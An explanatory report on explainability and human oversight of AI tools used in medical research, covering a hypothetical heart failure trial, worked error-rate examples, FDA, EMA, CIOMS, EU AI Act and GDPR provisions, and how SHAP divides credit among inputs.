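# Explainability and human oversight of AI in medical research decisions

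## Three decisions in medical research that AI now supports

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand the factors and logic behind an AI system's output or its general operation. Human oversight means that people choose the system, monitor it, correct it and switch it off if necessary. Both now matter in practice in medical research because AI tools do work that research staff used to do by hand. The tools search hospital records for patients who fit a study, classify hospital admissions by whether they count as a study outcome, and search databases of suspected side effects for patterns worth investigating. People are still responsible for the results, but how much of a tool's workings they can see and how much of its output they check vary widely.

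A hypothetical study illustrates where researchers use these tools. A group of hospitals wants to test a new tablet for heart failure, a condition in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. Half the participants will take the tablet and half a placebo. The investigators will count how many in each half are admitted to hospital for heart failure.

### Who is included

The investigators first choose which patients enter the study. This step is called cohort selection, and it applies both to trials like this one and to analyses of existing records. The protocol lists the criteria: a diagnosis of heart failure, current symptoms, certain medicines and no severe kidney disease. The data come from patients' electronic health records. A database query can search the fixed fields, which hold diagnosis codes, laboratory values and prescriptions. But according to *The potential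 of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, a large share of the information that decides eligibility is in free-text notes, such as a comment that a patient gets breathless on the stairs, which has no code. A screening tool processes both the fields and the notes and gives an answer on each criterion for each patient. Study staff then decide whom to invite.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, tested AI screening of patients for a real heart failure trial. According to its registry entry for the experiment, *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models*, a structured query first picked possible candidates from the system's data warehouse. The researchers then randomly assigned 4,476 patients to screening either by staff who read charts by hand or by RECTIFIER, a tool built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts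 of text to read and write language. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* reports 458 eligible patients and 35 enrolments with the tool, compared with 284 and 19 without it. Staff briefly reviewed the charts that RECTIFIER had marked eligible before anyone telephoned the patients, but this review could not catch patients the tool had wrongly rejected.

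### Whether an admission counts

Eight months into the invented study, a participant arrives at hospital breathless, with swollen legs and a chest infection. Either his heart failure has worsened, or he has pneumonia and his heart failure is incidental. Endpoint extraction means determining from records or images whether and when a study outcome occurred. Here the tool uses his discharge letter, X-ray report, blood tests and drug chart. It returns a yes or a no, often with a score for how certain the classification is.

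In large trials, a panel of physicians called a clinical events committee usually judges each record against a written definition. Cunningham, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this review the gold standard in *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure*. They note that it takes a lot of time and expertise, so they tested an automated reader of records against it. In the invented study, the committee might review every admission alongside the tool's suggestion, or only those with an intermediate score. Either way, the final list goes to the statistician, and the trial's result depends on it.

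### Whether a cluster of reports deserves investigation

The tablet succeeds and goes on sale. Doctors, patients and the manufacturer send reports of suspected side effects to national and company databases. Collecting and investigating these reports is called pharmacovigilance. In the second year, one database holds 400 reports on the tablet, and 20 of them, or 5%, mention liver injury, compared with 1% of reports on all other drugs combined. A signal detection tool searches safety data for pairs of drugs and events that may reflect a new side effect. In its simplest form, it divides the first percentage by the second. The resulting ratio of 5 puts the tablet and liver injury high on the tool's list of pairs.

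A ratio of 5 does not prove causation, because a news story can set off a burst of reports and two people may have reported the same patient. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) uses "signal" to mean information that suggests a new and possibly causal association, or a new aspect of a known one, and that is likely enough to justify checking. Experts from regulators, companies and universities wrote the report for the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). A safety assessor therefore reads the 20 reports, removes duplicates and looks for other explanations, such as alcohol or a second medicine. The assessor can then close the matter, keep watching, or start a formal evaluation with trial data and new studies.

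### Rules, classifiers and language models

Three kinds of tools support these decisions. A written rule is an instruction composed by a person, such as "count the admission if its first diagnosis code begins with I50", the international code for heart failure. Anyone can read it, and it gives the same answer every time. A trained classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled, such as several thousand admissions with the committee's decision on each, and returns a category or a probability for every new case. An LLM can work without such a set of examples. Staff ask a question in ordinary language and the model returns text, which may be only a yes or no or may include reasons. It may give different answers when asked the same question about the same record.

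Rules are the oldest of the three kinds. Drug safety databases have used them to rank pairs of drugs and events since the late 1990s, according to CIOMS, and they remain the most common way to find duplicate reports, although trained methods do this better. By 2025 a few organisations also routinely used trained tools to spot duplicates, code drug names and sort incoming reports, while LLMs in drug safety were mostly in early trials. Many working systems combine more than one kind, as the Boston screening did by running a written query first and then an LLM.

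### Counting the errors

In *Identification of heart failure hospitalization from NHS Digital data*, Soltani, Bradley and colleagues (2024) checked a rule as simple as the I50 one against expert review of the medical records of 504 patients at a heart centre in Manchester. The reviewers, who could not see the codes, counted an admission only if the records had a physician's note that it was for heart failure, documented symptoms such as breathlessness, and either a supporting finding, such as fluid on the lungs, or treatment with diuretics.

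| | Experts found a heart failure admission | Experts found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flagged the patient | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Rule did not flag the patient | 6 | 475 | 481 |
| Total | 10 | 494 | 504 |

Sensitivity is the share of true events that a tool finds, here 4 of 10 (40%). Specificity is the share of patients without an event whom the tool does not flag, here 475 of 494 (96.2%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had the event, here 4 of 23 (17.4%). Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". The sensitivity estimate is rough because there were only ten true events, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%.

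Accuracy, the share of all patients a tool classifies correctly, would hide the problem. The rule was correct for 479 of 504 patients (95%), but a tool that never flagged anyone would have been correct for 98%.

When Soltani and colleagues loosened the rule to accept an I50 code in any of the 20 diagnosis positions on the record, it found all ten events but flagged 220 patients. Many of the false alarms came from planned procedures. Of the 33 patients whom at least one of the team's code lists wrongly flagged on the first diagnosis, 26 had come in for one, most often to have a cardiac device fitted or revised.

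Predictive value also depends on how common the event is. In a group where half the patients had a heart failure admission, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value above 90%. This is one reason figures differ between hospitals. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* cites an estimate that about 40% of admissions with a primary heart failure code fail on detailed review, while the Manchester figure was 19 of 23.

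If the invented trial has 1,000 patients in each group, and 100 on placebo and 70 on the tablet truly go into hospital for heart failure, the tablet reduces admissions by 30%. At the Manchester error rates, the rule finds 40 of the 100 and 28 of the 70. It also adds about 35 false events in the placebo group and 36 in the tablet group, which brings the counts to 75 and 64, a reduction of about 15%. The trial would therefore show only about half of the tablet's true benefit, even though the rule's error rates were the same in both groups.

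### How research differs from care

Nobody in that example received the wrong treatment. This is the main way research differs from care. Weissler, Naumann and colleagues (2021) found in *The role of machine learning in clinical research* that care had drawn most of the attention. When a diagnostic tool errs at the bedside, the error affects one patient, and the doctor can compare the output with the patient she is treating. An error in research enters a dataset and then an average, which guides the treatment of people who never took part, perhaps for decades.

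The people affected by an error are also badly placed to notice it. Patients aren't told when the screening tool rules them out, and the participant with the chest infection will probably never learn how the study classified his admission. If enough of the patients ruled out have something in common, the trial will produce little evidence about people like them. Weissler and colleagues warn that selection tools may miss subgroups who would have benefited, and that the risk may be greater for rural, remote and underserved patients, who have less contact with health care.

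In drug safety, CIOMS expects challenges to an AI output to come mostly from people inside the process, such as safety and quality staff, developers and inspecting regulators. In trials, too, the demand for explanations comes mostly from insiders. An investigator wants to know why the tool excluded a particular patient. A statistician is more concerned with whether errors are spread evenly across the trial's two arms, since a drug that leaves traces in patients' notes could lead the tool to classify their hospital admissions differently. Auditors and regulators review the decision months or years later, so they need a single record of the output, the explanation and the human decision.

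### Four words that people confuse

Explainability is closely related to interpretability, transparency and faithfulness. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough that a person can read the basis of its output from its structure, as with a short decision tree. Transparency means disclosing that a system is in use, as well as its data, design, performance and limits. Explainability is one part of transparency. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the output.

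The breathless participant's admission shows that transparency, interpretability and faithful explanation can occur separately. Suppose one vendor classifies the admission with a neural network of many millions of adjustable numbers and publishes the design, training data and error rates. The system is transparent, but nobody can tell the committee why this admission counted. Another vendor uses a three-line rule that any physician could follow, but keeps it secret and sends the hospital only a yes or a no. That model is interpretable, but this doesn't help the committee, which can't see the rule. A secret network might come with an exact tally of how each of 4,000 inputs moved the score. The tally would be faithful to the model but useless to a human reader.

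Explainability alone can mislead physicians. For example, the vendor of a closed LLM might explain only that the model compares the discharge letter with the study's definition of heart failure. For one patient, the model might state that its reason was fluid on the lungs in the X-ray, when its output actually depended on the name of the ward. The physicians would then understand fairly well how the tool works in general but be wrong about why it produced this patient's result. This is a real danger with LLMs because, as CIOMS cautions, the reasons they write do not directly show the computation and may be rationalisations after the fact.

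The official definitions that CIOMS quotes disagree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses "explainability" for understanding how a system reached a given result and "interpretability" for understanding how the underlying technology works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" for the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, which is close to ISO's "interpretability", and uses "interpretability" for what an output means given the system's purpose. For the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explainability means that people affected by an outcome should be able to understand how it came about, so that they can challenge it. A vendor that promises "explainability" may mean any of these, so a buyer does well to ask which.

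### In the loop, on the loop, in command

CIOMS takes its terms for human oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. In the heart failure study, a committee physician would confirm or change the tool's classification of each admission before it entered the trial data. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, software links duplicate side effect reports overnight, and a safety officer checks a sample each week and can undo the links. With a human in command, people decide whether, when and how to use the system. The trial's steering committee might allow an LLM to screen charts, forbid it to classify outcomes, and keep the power to withdraw it.

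Sources draw the boundaries differently, as CIOMS acknowledges, and one tool can fall under more than one heading. In the Boston trial, a staff member checked every chart that RECTIFIER had marked eligible, which put a human in the loop for acceptances, but this check did not cover rejections.

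## What regulators ask for, and when it binds

Drug regulators have written the most detailed advice on explaining and supervising AI in medical research, but it is voluntary and some is still in draft. The European Union's AI Act is binding and has strong provisions on explanation and human oversight, but those provisions don't cover most research tools. Older rules on clinical trials, data protection and research ethics also bind researchers, but they contain little about AI.

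### The FDA's seven steps

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for a trial or a drug. It covers AI that produces information or data to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. "Regulatory decision" includes steps companies take to meet the agency's requirements, so the draft can apply to all three decisions in the heart failure study. The draft's examples of AI use include assessing trial outcomes in large datasets and processing reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale.

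The draft excludes drug discovery and AI that only makes work more efficient, for instance by allocating staff or drafting a submission, as long as this has no effect on patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. If a chart-screening tool tends to reject patients whose notes are short, it changes whom the trial's result describes, which would weaken a company's argument that the tool only speeds up recruitment. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure whether their use is covered to ask early.

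For uses within its scope, the FDA proposes seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest, meaning the specific question that the model helps to answer.
2. Define the context of use: the model's role and scope, and whether other evidence will also inform the answer.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
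7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The main ideas in the first three steps come from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to the answer, relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer were wrong. The FDA recommends also considering how probable that outcome is. Because both ratings depend on how the model is used, the same model can carry a high risk in one job and a lower one in another.

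The risk determines how much the sponsor has to show in step 4. For a low-risk model, the FDA may ask for very little. For a high-risk one, it may ask for the model's inputs and architecture, where the training data came from, how people labelled them, how the sponsor trained the model, and how it performed on test data independent of the development data. Every performance figure should have a confidence interval. If a person is in the loop, the sponsor should test the human and the AI as a team, not just the model.

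None of the seven steps calls for an explanation of individual outputs. The FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, and to address this it asks for "methodological transparency", such as a detailed account in the submission of how the sponsor developed the model. A black box (a model whose workings nobody can interpret) could therefore satisfy the draft if the sponsor documented it well and it performed well enough in tests.

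### One tool in two roles

Suppose the heart failure trial uses an LLM to process the record of every hospital admission. At first it lists charts for staff to read, and physicians decide which admissions count. Later, to save money, the sponsor lets the LLM decide alone. The question of interest in both roles is whether the participant went into hospital for heart failure.

The FDA tells sponsors to rate the consequence from the question, regardless of how they use the model. The count of admissions determines whether the tablet appears to work, so the consequence is high in both roles and only the model's influence changes. The first two rows below are the FDA's worked examples, and the other two apply the same reasoning to the heart failure trial.

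| Use of the AI | Other evidence | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which trial participants can go home after a dose that may cause a life-threatening reaction | None | High | High | High |
| Checking the fill level of drug vials | Staff measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |
| Suggesting charts for staff to read | Staff read the suggested charts and a sample of the rest | Low | High | Medium |
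| Deciding alone whether an admission counts | None | High | High | High |

The medium rating for suggesting charts depends on staff also reading a sample of the charts the LLM doesn't suggest. In the vial example, staff measure some vials from every batch whatever the AI reports. If the trial's staff read only the charts on the LLM's list, the LLM's output alone determines the outcome for every admission left off, as RECTIFIER's did for the patients it rejected in Boston, and its influence would be hard to call low.

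An example with invented error rates shows what physician review adds. As before, the true counts are 100 events among 1,000 participants on placebo and 70 among 1,000 on the tablet, a reduction of 30%. In this example, the LLM finds 80% of the events and wrongly flags 2% of the other participants. If physicians read every flagged chart and make no mistakes, they remove all the false alarms and count 80 events on placebo and 56 on the tablet. The reduction is still 30%, but the estimate is less precise because the trial has lost a fifth of its events. If the LLM decides alone, the false alarms stay in, the counts become 98 and 75, and the reduction shrinks to about 24%.

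If a model falls short in step 7, the FDA says the sponsor can gather more evidence or data, add controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or give up the intended use. The sponsor can also reduce the model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence, which here would mean returning the decision to the physicians.

### Whether the guidance is final

The FDA has not finalised the guidance. No final version appears in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists the drug guidances the agency issued between 12 January and 20 October 2026. The agency's drug centre also still calls it a draft on its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The draft is labelled "Not for Implementation". Even a final version would contain only recommendations, and sponsors could use another approach that satisfies the law. The underlying laws are binding, however, so a company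 must report side effects properly whatever technology it uses, and FDA inspectors can ask to see how it does so.

It is uncertain when the draft will be made final. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact for questions, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reported that in July 2026 the drug centre added another AI document to its plans, on checking the software of AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The centre does not have to follow those plans.

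Under an executive order, federal agencies now write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", which affects searches for these documents. The FDA (2026) warns that both terms may appear on its website during the transition.

### What EMA asks of opaque models

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, goes further than the FDA on explanation. Its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) prefers transparent models, meaning interpretable ones, to support fairness and accountability and to prevent bias. EMA accepts that several of the best-performing designs give only limited insight into how they work. A developer may use a black-box model after showing that interpretable models perform poorly or are not robust enough. The developer should then document the architecture, training and test results, and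 plan in advance how to monitor the model and manage the risks of its opacity.

EMA also wants developers to use explanation methods "whenever possible", both for the model as a whole and for individual outputs. It names SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. For models that process images, it recommends maps of the regions that influenced the output. These are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. EMA assumes that such explanations are faithful enough to be useful for review, which researchers dispute.

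EMA uses two labels instead of the FDA's single risk rating. "High patient risk" applies to systems that affect patient safety, and "high regulatory impact" to those that substantially affect a regulator's decision. An LLM that counted heart failure admissions on its own would have high regulatory impact, because the trial's main result would depend on it. It might pose little patient risk, since its output wouldn't change how doctors treated the participants. A model that chose participants' doses could pose a high patient risk even in a small early trial.

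Either label brings heavier demands. Unless EMA has already qualified the method for that use, its assessors or inspectors may ask for the model's full architecture, the development logs, the training data and a description of how the data were processed. The rules are strictest for pivotal trials, the late-stage studies on which approval mainly rests. If a model helps determine the main outcome, EMA wants the sponsor to test it beforehand on newly collected data and freeze it before anyone learns which participants took the drug. EMA does not accept a model that keeps learning during the trial. If the sponsor makes an unplanned change after opening the data, EMA treats the analysis as post hoc and unfit to confirm that the drug works.

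Commercial LLMs fit badly into this scheme. When a sponsor uses another company's model in a high-impact role, EMA expects the vendor to have supplied these details through EMA's qualification procedure, but many vendors keep them secret. A sponsor also cannot freeze a model that the vendor updates without notice.

EMA allows more freedom in drug safety work, where models that sort side effect reports or detect signals can keep learning while in use if the company validates and monitors them and documents how they perform. All models should have a risk plan that covers how to suspend them, and EMA stresses this most for systems without a human in the loop.

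A reflection paper records the agency's thinking and creates no legal duty by itself. But EMA evaluates the resulting evidence, so a sponsor that ignores the paper risks having to defend that choice when it applies for approval. In notes of a February 2026 meeting with industry, EMA (2026) listed plans for more specific guidance on AI in clinical development and in pharmacovigilance, with a concept paper to precede the clinical development draft. At a later meeting, EMA confirmed that it would open the concept paper to public comment and invited companies to give technical feedback in writing or at a forum in November.

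### Joint principles and expert advice

EMA and the FDA published ten shared principles in January 2026, three of which directly concern explanation and oversight. Principle 7 of EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for good design and suitable data, "considering interpretability, explainability, and predictive performance". Principle 8 calls for performance assessments that "evaluate the complete system including human-AI interactions". Principle 10 calls for plain-language information for users and patients about a tool's context of use, performance, limitations, underlying data, updates, and "interpretability or explainability".

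The wording is firmer on testing than on explanation. Where staff act on a model's output, a developer that tested only the model would plainly depart from principle 8. Principle 7 only calls for developers to consider explainability alongside performance, and it does not state which takes priority when they conflict. A company could tell users that nobody can explain its tool's outputs and still claim to follow principle 10. The principles are not binding, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), but regulators intend to build later guidance on them.

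According to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*, the group behind the CIOMS report on drug safety monitoring first met in Geneva in May 2022, after the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns had produced an unprecedented volume of side effect reports. It met twelve times and published the report on 4 December 2025. The group's starting document listed benefits of automation, such as freeing experts from repetitive tasks, but warned that a narrow focus on efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that human judgement adds.

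CIOMS is an international non-governmental organisation that the World Health Organization and UNESCO founded in 1949. It cannot make law or inspect companies, but its advice can become common practice. For example, companies and regulators in many countries adopted its standard form for reporting suspected side effects. For now, departing from the 2025 report breaks no rule, though an inspector might reasonably ask a company what it does instead.

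### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers all industries. *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI* (Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou, 2024) states that the Act regulates only a small subset of the AI systems in the life sciences, mainly because it exempts research and defines "high-risk" narrowly.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The exemption applies to both universities and companies. A classifier that a hospital built only to count outcomes in its studies seems to qualify. A screening tool built on a commercial LLM is a harder case, because the hospital made the tool for research but the vendor sells the underlying model for general use. The vendor keeps its own duties under the Act, and according to the preamble,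 other AI systems do not become exempt just because researchers use them. Signal detection on a marketed drug fits the exemption less easily, because the law requires companies to do it and its purpose is therefore not only scientific.

Outside the exemption, the strong duties apply only to high-risk systems. One group of these is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an independent assessment before sale. This group includes many medical devices. The other group is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare services. Annex III does not mention choosing study participants, classifying study outcomes or searching safety reports. Simmons & Simmons conclude that most AI used in the life of a medicine will fall outside the high-risk requirements, and that medical devices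 may too.

A research tool is most likely to count as high-risk when it also guides a participant's care. The EMA notes that software for the clinical management of an individual patient may be a medical device. An AI used to decide which participants can safely go home after a dose, as in the FDA's example, could therefore fall under Europe's medical device rules and, through them, the AI Act.

For high-risk systems, the Act is quite specific:

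- Article 13 requires a design transparent enough for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking.
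- Article 86 gives a person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's part in a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses in Annex III but does not extend to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

Article 86 would not give participants a right to an explanation just because their dose depends on a high-risk device.

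The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, whether or not a use is listed as high-risk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but they are narrower for decisions that use health data. An organisation that relies on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and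 contest the decision.

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to explain clearly the procedure and principles it had actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. This is closer to a right to a faithful explanation than anything in the FDA's draft.

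Whether Article 22 applies to a research tool depends on how the decision affects the patient. Classifying a past hospital admission as a study outcome changes the dataset but normally has no effect on the participant, so the article would rarely apply. Screening patients for a trial is less clear. If software rejects a patient and nobody looks at the chart, the decision is fully automated. Missing a trial of an additional heart failure tablet probably isn't a significant effect in the law's sense, but missing a trial might be for someone with cancer who has run out of treatments.

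Adding a token human review does not exempt a decision from the rule on automated decisions. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice went further and held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A hospital whose staff nearly always followed a screening score could face the same argument.

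### Draft Annex 22, a rule for factories

Draft Annex 22, the strictest European text on LLMs, would add AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines. It does not apply to cohort selection, endpoint extraction or signal detection, but it is useful here, mainly as a comparison, because it sets out in unusual detail what a human reviewer is for.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari. The European Commission and an international body of inspectors consulted on it from July to October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, EMA said it expected a final text by the end of the year.

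The draft covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these it allows only models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and LLMs "should not be used in critical GMP [good manufacturing practice] applications". A manufacturer may use them for less critical work if qualified people take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. Trials have no comparable ban. A sponsor could propose an LLM to EMA for classifying a trial's main outcome, but the model would have to meet the agency's requirements for testing and freezing it.

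Annex 22 also lets the manufacturer test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". Someone may need to review every output, depending on how critical the task is and how much the model has been tested. The process as a whole must perform at least as well as the one it replaces, so the manufacturer first has to measure how well people do the job now.

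Pharmaceutical Online describes a case that gives reason for caution about this trade. A client of Bhandari's used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of problems on production lines, and its quality team approved each rating. The tool had never trained on data from one site and rated every problem there as medium or low, including some serious ones. Each rating looked plausible to the reviewers, and someone found the pattern only by comparing several months of results. A trial committee that reviewed one admission at a time could miss the same kind of error.

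The draft requires someone to review the features that drove the model's decisions before approving the test results. It also suggests that the model could mark low-confidence cases as "undecided" so that a person handles them. A trial sponsor could adopt the same arrangements voluntarily.

### Studies that never reach a drug regulator

Many academic researchers use AI in studies whose results they never submit to the FDA or EMA, typically analyses of existing hospital records. In the EU, a university running a clinical trial of a medicine needs authorisation, just as a company does. In the United States, researchers can often study a drug already on the market without applying to the FDA if they meet certain conditions. The regulators' AI advice does not directly govern work they never see, so the remaining checks are ethics committees, good clinical practice and journals.

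The *Declaration of Helsinki*, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, requires a committee to approve the protocol before the research begins. National law often makes this binding. US federal rules, for example, require ethics review of most federally funded research on people. Committees weigh consent, privacy and the risks to participants. They can ask how a screening tool works or who checks its rejections, but no general standard requires them to. Studies of existing records often qualify for an exemption or a waiver of consent, so a patient may never learn that an AI tool read their notes.

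Good clinical practice is the international standard for running trials. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and the drug industry, adopted the current version, ICH E6(R3), in January 2025. The EU has applied it since July 2025. It mainly covers trials whose results will go to regulators, though its principles may also guide other trials of medicines if local rules provide for this. EU law requires academic trials of medicines to follow good clinical practice too.

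ICH E6(R3) sets requirements for computerised systems in general. Sponsors have to validate these systems in proportion to their importance, train the people who use them and keep a record of changes to data. A sponsor that hires a vendor remains responsible for the work. EMA expects AI in trials to meet these requirements. The records would let an inspector reconstruct who changed a classification and when, but not why the model produced it.

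Journal requirements apply last, after the study is over. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors who used AI to collect or analyse data to describe its use in the methods section. RECORD, a 2015 checklist for studies of routine health data, is more useful for cohort selection and endpoint extraction. Authors following it should list the codes and algorithms they used to select patients and classify outcomes, and report any validation. The checklist was written mainly for rules such as the I50 code, which a reader can repeat exactly. With an LLM, authors would have to report at least the prompt and the model version for a reader to get close to the same result.

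Other checklists have AI in their names but may not apply. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers trials in which an AI system is the intervention being tested, and says researchers should report how people interacted with the system and what errors it made. A drug trial that used AI only to find participants or count outcomes would fall outside it. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, so it would apply to a paper about the classifier itself. An editor can reject a paper that ignores these standards, but only after the researchers have excluded patients and counted outcomes.

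| Text | Scope | Force | On explanation | On human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | AI evidence for decisions on drug safety, effectiveness or quality | Draft; non-binding even when final | Describe the model, data and methods; no explanation of each output | Test the human and AI as a team if a person is in the loop |
| EMA reflection paper, 2024 | AI throughout the life of a medicine | Advisory | Prefer interpretable models; justify black boxes and add post-hoc explanations where possible | Monitor performance and plan how to suspend the model |
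| EMA and FDA principles, 2026 | AI that generates or analyses evidence on drugs | Non-binding | Consider explainability in design; inform users and patients in plain language | Assess the whole system, including how people use it |
| CIOMS report, 2025 | Drug safety monitoring | Expert advice | Treat an LLM's stated reasons with caution | People may be in the loop, on the loop or in command |
| EU AI Act | AI in all industries, with an exemption for systems made solely for research | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Articles 13 and 86, for high-risk systems | Article 14, for high-risk systems |
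| GDPR | Personal data; Article 22 covers fully automated decisions with significant effects | Binding | Meaningful information about the logic | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| Draft Annex 22 | Manufacture of medicines only | Draft on 4 November 2026 | Review the features behind the model's decisions | Monitor reviewers; no LLMs in critical uses |
| ICH E6(R3) | Mainly trials for submission to regulators | Applies through national and EU law | No AI-specific duty; validation and traceable records | Sponsors and investigators remain responsible |
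| Ethics review | Research on people, with exemptions for some records studies | Often binding under national law | At the committee's discretion | At the committee's discretion |
| Journal standards | Published studies | A condition of publication at some journals | Report the AI's use and the selection and outcome algorithms | CONSORT-AI asks how people interacted with an AI under test |

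## How explanations are produced and how they are tested

EMA advises adding SHAP, LIME or heat maps to an opaque model, but these help a reviewer only if the explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model produced its output. A reviewer can see directly how an interpretable model works. Most other methods give approximations, and an LLM can generate a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer. Researchers look for unfaithful explanations by altering the input or the model and checking whether the output and the explanation change as they should.

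### Models that people can read

Suppose the heart failure trial classified admissions with a points score. An admission gets 3 points if heart failure is the first diagnosis, 2 if the patient had a diuretic by drip and 2 if the X-ray report mentions fluid on the lungs. It loses 2 if the patient had antibiotics for a chest infection. An admission with 4 or more points counts as a study outcome. The breathless participant had pneumonia as his first diagnosis, a diuretic by drip, fluid on the lungs and antibiotics. He scores 2, so his admission doesn't count. A committee physician can see that he would have scored 4 without the antibiotics, and might object that people with worsening heart failure catch chest infections too.

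This explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself. CIOMS gives small decision trees, rule-based classifiers and regression models as examples of this type. These models become harder to read as they grow, and nobody can keep a tree with 900 branches in mind. The score may also depend on a step that nobody can read. For example, if an LLM processes the X-ray report and passes on "fluid: yes", a reader can see the points but not why the LLM answered "yes".

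A readable model can still be unfair. CIOMS warns that a model with no field for age may be biased against an age group through other inputs, which could include the number of past prescriptions. It also cautions against assuming that a readable model must perform worse than an opaque one. A sponsor can find out which performs better only by building both and comparing them on the same records.

### SHAP divides a score among the inputs

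SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a post-hoc method for models that nobody can read. It takes the model, one patient's data and a set of comparison patients, and returns a number for each input. The numbers add up to the difference between this patient's score and the score the model gives with no information about the patient. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each member adds:

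φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in a group S, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only those inputs. The sum runs over every group that leaves out i, including the empty group. The second bracket is what i adds to the group's score. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the members of S come before i if the inputs arrive in random order.

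A hypothetical model scores a patient's eligibility for the heart failure trial from two inputs: a blood test that suggests strain on the heart, and the phrase "breathless on the stairs" in a note. The score is 0.10 with neither input, 0.30 with only the blood test, 0.20 with only the phrase, and 0.70 with both. The inputs can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

| Order of arrival | Blood test adds | Phrase adds |
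|---|---|---|
| Blood test first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Phrase first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The credits of 0.35 and 0.25 sum to 0.60, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.70. But they don't show how much of that rise depends on having both inputs. The blood test alone adds 0.20, and the phrase alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.30 appears only when the record contains both, and the formula splits it equally between them.

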